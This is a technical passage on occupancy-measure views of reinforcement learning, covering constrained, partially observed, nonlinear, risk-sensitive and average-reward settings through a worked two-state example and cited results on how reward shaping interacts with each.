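Suppose that in the two-state example the agent pays a deposit of 1 when it goes from x to y and gets it back when it returns. Its expected discounted net payment, u − v, must not exceed 1/4. Go-stay has a net payment of 1/2, so the limit cuts off only that corner. Under R0, the best allowed deterministic policy is stay-stay, with a return of 1. The best allowed policy overall is at (1/4, 0), halfway along the edge from stay-stay to go-stay. It goes from x to y with probability 1/3, always stays in y, and has a return of 1.25.

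Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every unconstrained optimum exceeds the constraint's limit, every constrained optimum meets it exactly. If a constrained optimum stayed below the limit, mixing a little of an unconstrained optimum's occupancy measure into its own would raise the return without exceeding the limit. The proof considers all memoryless policies. If a neural network can't represent a constrained optimum, the best policy it can represent may stay below the limit.

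Each limit adds one equation, which raises the earlier bound on the number of positive entries by one. With k limits, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most k states.

Shaping, redistributing and scaling the reward still preserve the optimal policies, because the cost limit doesn't depend on the reward. But shaping the cost function lowers every policy's cost by the same amount, so the designer must lower the limit by that amount too.

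Two rewards that have the same optimal policies without the limit can have different ones under it. R0 and R1 share the unconstrained optimum go-stay, but under R1 the best allowed policy is at (3/4, 1/2), where the agent always goes from x and stays in y with probability 0.6.

If a designer replaces the limit with a penalty proportional to the cost, an optimal policy can still break the limit. In the example, the right penalty weight is 1, which turns R0 into (0, −1, 1, 1). Every policy on the edge from stay-stay to go-stay is optimal for this reward, including go-stay, which breaks the limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the right weight reproduces the constrained optimum if the objective also has a strictly concave bonus such as entropy.

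A binding limit also makes it harder to infer rewards from behaviour. In another of their examples, an entropy-maximising agent at temperature 1 chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 2, but may take the better one at most 3/4 of the time. The agent takes the better action exactly 3/4 of the time, as it would for any reward gap of at least log 3, or about 1.1. An observer who doesn't know about the limit infers a gap of about 1.1 instead of 2, and so underestimates how often the agent would take the better action without the limit.

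### Partial observation

Suppose the two-state process always starts in x and the agent can't tell x from y. A memoryless policy must then go with the same probability q in both states. If d(x) and d(y) are the discounted visits to each state, this requires

η(x, go) d(y) = η(y, go) d(x)

Both sides are products of unknowns, so the equation is quadratic. In the coordinates u and v it becomes u² = v² + 2v, a curve from stay-stay at (0, 0) to go-go at (4/3, 2/3).

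Under R0, the two deterministic memoryless policies, at the ends of the curve, both have a return of 0. The best memoryless policy randomises, with q ≈ 0.37 and a return of 0.27. Memory helps here, although it wouldn't if the agent could see the state. An agent that goes once and then always stays gets a return of 1, the same as the best policy that can see the state.

Müller and Montúfar describe the feasible set for any finite process in which every policy visits every state. The flow equations still hold, but additional polynomial equations and inequalities express what the agent can't distinguish. If the state fully determines the observation, quadratic equations like the one above are enough. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022) gives their number as (|S| − |O|)(|A| − 1), where |O| is the number of observations.

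When an agent observes the state only partially and uses memoryless policies, the feasible set of occupancy measures still has corners, but its sides can be curved, so a linear function may reach its maximum away from the corners. Randomising helps only when an observation leaves the state uncertain, because some optimal memoryless policy takes a single action wherever the observation reveals the state. The return can also have several local maxima, and finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general.

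Shaping, redistribution and scaling still preserve the order of policies, but other changes may now preserve it too. For the agent that can't tell x from y, a reward of 1 for going from x gives a return of u, and a reward of 1 for going from y gives v. Both returns increase with q, so the two rewards rank this agent's policies identically, though no combination of shaping, redistribution and scaling turns one reward into the other. The proof that only those three changes preserve the order doesn't apply here, because it relies on mixing occupancy measures, and a mixture of two points on this curve generally isn't on the curve.

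### Nonlinear functions of occupancy

Milosevic and Scherf treat exploration, imitation and safety as maximising a function f(η) of the occupancy measure η under constraints. An exploring agent may maximise the entropy of the state-action pairs it visits, and an imitator may minimise the difference between its occupancy measure and an expert's. If f is concave and the constraints are convex, every local optimum over occupancy measures is global.

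In the original two-state example, the agent explores most evenly when it tosses a coin at every step, which makes all four entries of η equal. This point is inside the kite. No reward can make it the only optimum, because the optimal points of a reward always form a face.

A reward can still guide a small step, because f is almost linear near the current policy. The reward for each pair (s, a) is the slope of f with respect to η(s, a). For exploration, this reward is higher for pairs the agent visits less often. If the agent stays with probability 3/4 in both states, going has a higher reward than staying. Fully maximising this reward leads to go-go, which visits only two of the four pairs, so the agent must move a little and then recompute the reward.

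Milosevic and Scherf point out that common actor-critic methods already work this way, adjusting a policy in small steps using estimated advantages, so they can handle a nonlinear f. Q-learning needs modification to do so because it searches for the optimal policy of a fixed reward.

Shaping is harmless as before if f is added to the return, but it may not be if f is a nonlinear function of several returns. Suppose one reward gives 1 for staying in x, another gives 1 for staying in y, and the agent maximises the smaller of the two returns. The stay-stay policy is best, with a return of 1 under each reward. Subtracting 1/4 from every entry of the second reward lowers all its returns by 1/2. The best policy then leaves x with probability 1/5, although neither reward's ranking of policies has changed.

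Luo and Pappas study such functions for average costs. If the function improves whenever one of K costs falls and the others stay the same, some mixture of at most K deterministic policies is optimal. This mixture may lie inside a face of the polytope.

Another objective replaces the single reward with preferences between pairs of outcomes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) assign a number to each pair of state-action pairs, positive if the first is preferred. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it on average. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a by equal margins in a single state, the only optimal policy chooses all three equally often. No reward can express this cycle. Still, the comparison is linear in each policy's occupancy measure, so a linear program of polynomial size finds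 an optimal policy if every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states.

### Risk

Risk depends on how returns vary between trajectories, which the occupancy measure doesn't determine. In the two-state process with an equal chance of starting in each state, tossing a coin once to choose between stay-go and go-stay has the same occupancy measure as staying with probability 3/4 at every step. But the variance of the return under R0 is 0.69 for the single toss and 0.56 for choosing at every step.

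Successor redistribution can matter to a risk-averse agent because rewards of 3 and −1 at even odds have the same mean as a constant reward of 1 but vary more. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistributing reward between reachable transitions does not preserve the returns of individual trajectories.

Shaping lowers the return of each trajectory by Φ(s₀). If Φ is the same in every possible start state, all returns shift equally and their variance stays the same. Otherwise, the variance can change. For example, with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 4, the returns of go-stay from x and y change from 1 and 2 to 1 and −2, and their variance rises from 0.25 to 2.25.

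### Average reward

Some tasks call for the highest average reward per step over an endless run, with no discounting. The occupancy measure then becomes the long-run fraction of time f(s, a) that the agent spends on each state-action pair. These fractions sum to 1 and satisfy

Σₐ f(s, a) = Σ f(s', a') P(s | s', a')

for every state s, where the right-hand sum runs over all pairs (s', a'). The solutions with no negative entries again form a polytope, and the average reward is f · R. But some policies with memory have no long-run fractions. For example, an agent may stay in x for one step, in y for two, in x for four and so on, so that its share of time in x keeps oscillating.

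Colaço Carr and colleagues restate the standard result that if every deterministic policy leads to a single set of recurring states, then each point of the polytope is the long-run behaviour of some memoryless policy, and the start state doesn't matter. The two-state example fails this condition because the stay-stay policy keeps the agent in whichever state it starts in.

Its polytope is a triangle whose corners represent always staying in x, always staying in y and shuttling between them. If we multiply the kite's occupancy measures by 1 − γ and let γ approach 1, the kite converges to this triangle. With an equal chance of starting in each state, stay-stay ends up halfway along the side between always staying in x and always staying in y, so a deterministic policy need not be at a corner.

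If the agent always starts in x, no memoryless policy reaches any point strictly between the endpoints of that side. An agent that sometimes leaves each state keeps spending time on moves, and an agent that never leaves one of the states eventually stays in x or y forever. The achievable set is therefore the triangle with that side removed except for its endpoints, which isn't convex.

Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, use this process to show that a constrained problem may have no optimal memoryless policy. The agent earns 1 for each step it stays in y but must spend at least half its time staying in x. If it leaves x with a small probability ε and leaves y with probability ε/(1 − 2ε), it meets the constraint exactly and earns an average of 1/2 − ε/(1 − ε) per step. This average approaches 1/2 as ε shrinks, but no memoryless policy attains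 1/2. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether to stay in x or y forever does attain 1/2 and meets the constraint, when both are averaged over the coin toss.

Yu and colleagues prove that memoryless policies achieve every corner and every interior point, leaving gaps only on the boundary, if some memoryless policy keeps revisiting every state except those that all policies eventually leave for good. Some deterministic policy is therefore still optimal when there is no constraint, and memoryless policies can get arbitrarily close to the best value when there is one.

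The match can fail more badly if the agent can't move between parts of the process. If the agent can leave neither x nor y once it is there, an agent that starts in x can never reach y. But the equations don't include the start distribution, so the polytope still includes always staying in y. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) notes that research often leaves out processes with several separate recurring sets.

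Shaping for average reward must use a discount of 1, which adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. These terms cancel along a trajectory except at its ends, so their long-run average is zero. Shaping for a discounted objective can change which policy has the highest average reward. Under R0, that policy is to stay in y. The shaped reward (0, 2, −1, −4) preserves the order of policies at γ = 1/2, but it changes the best policy for average reward. Staying in y and shuttling between x and y both average −1 per step under this reward, while staying in x averages 0.
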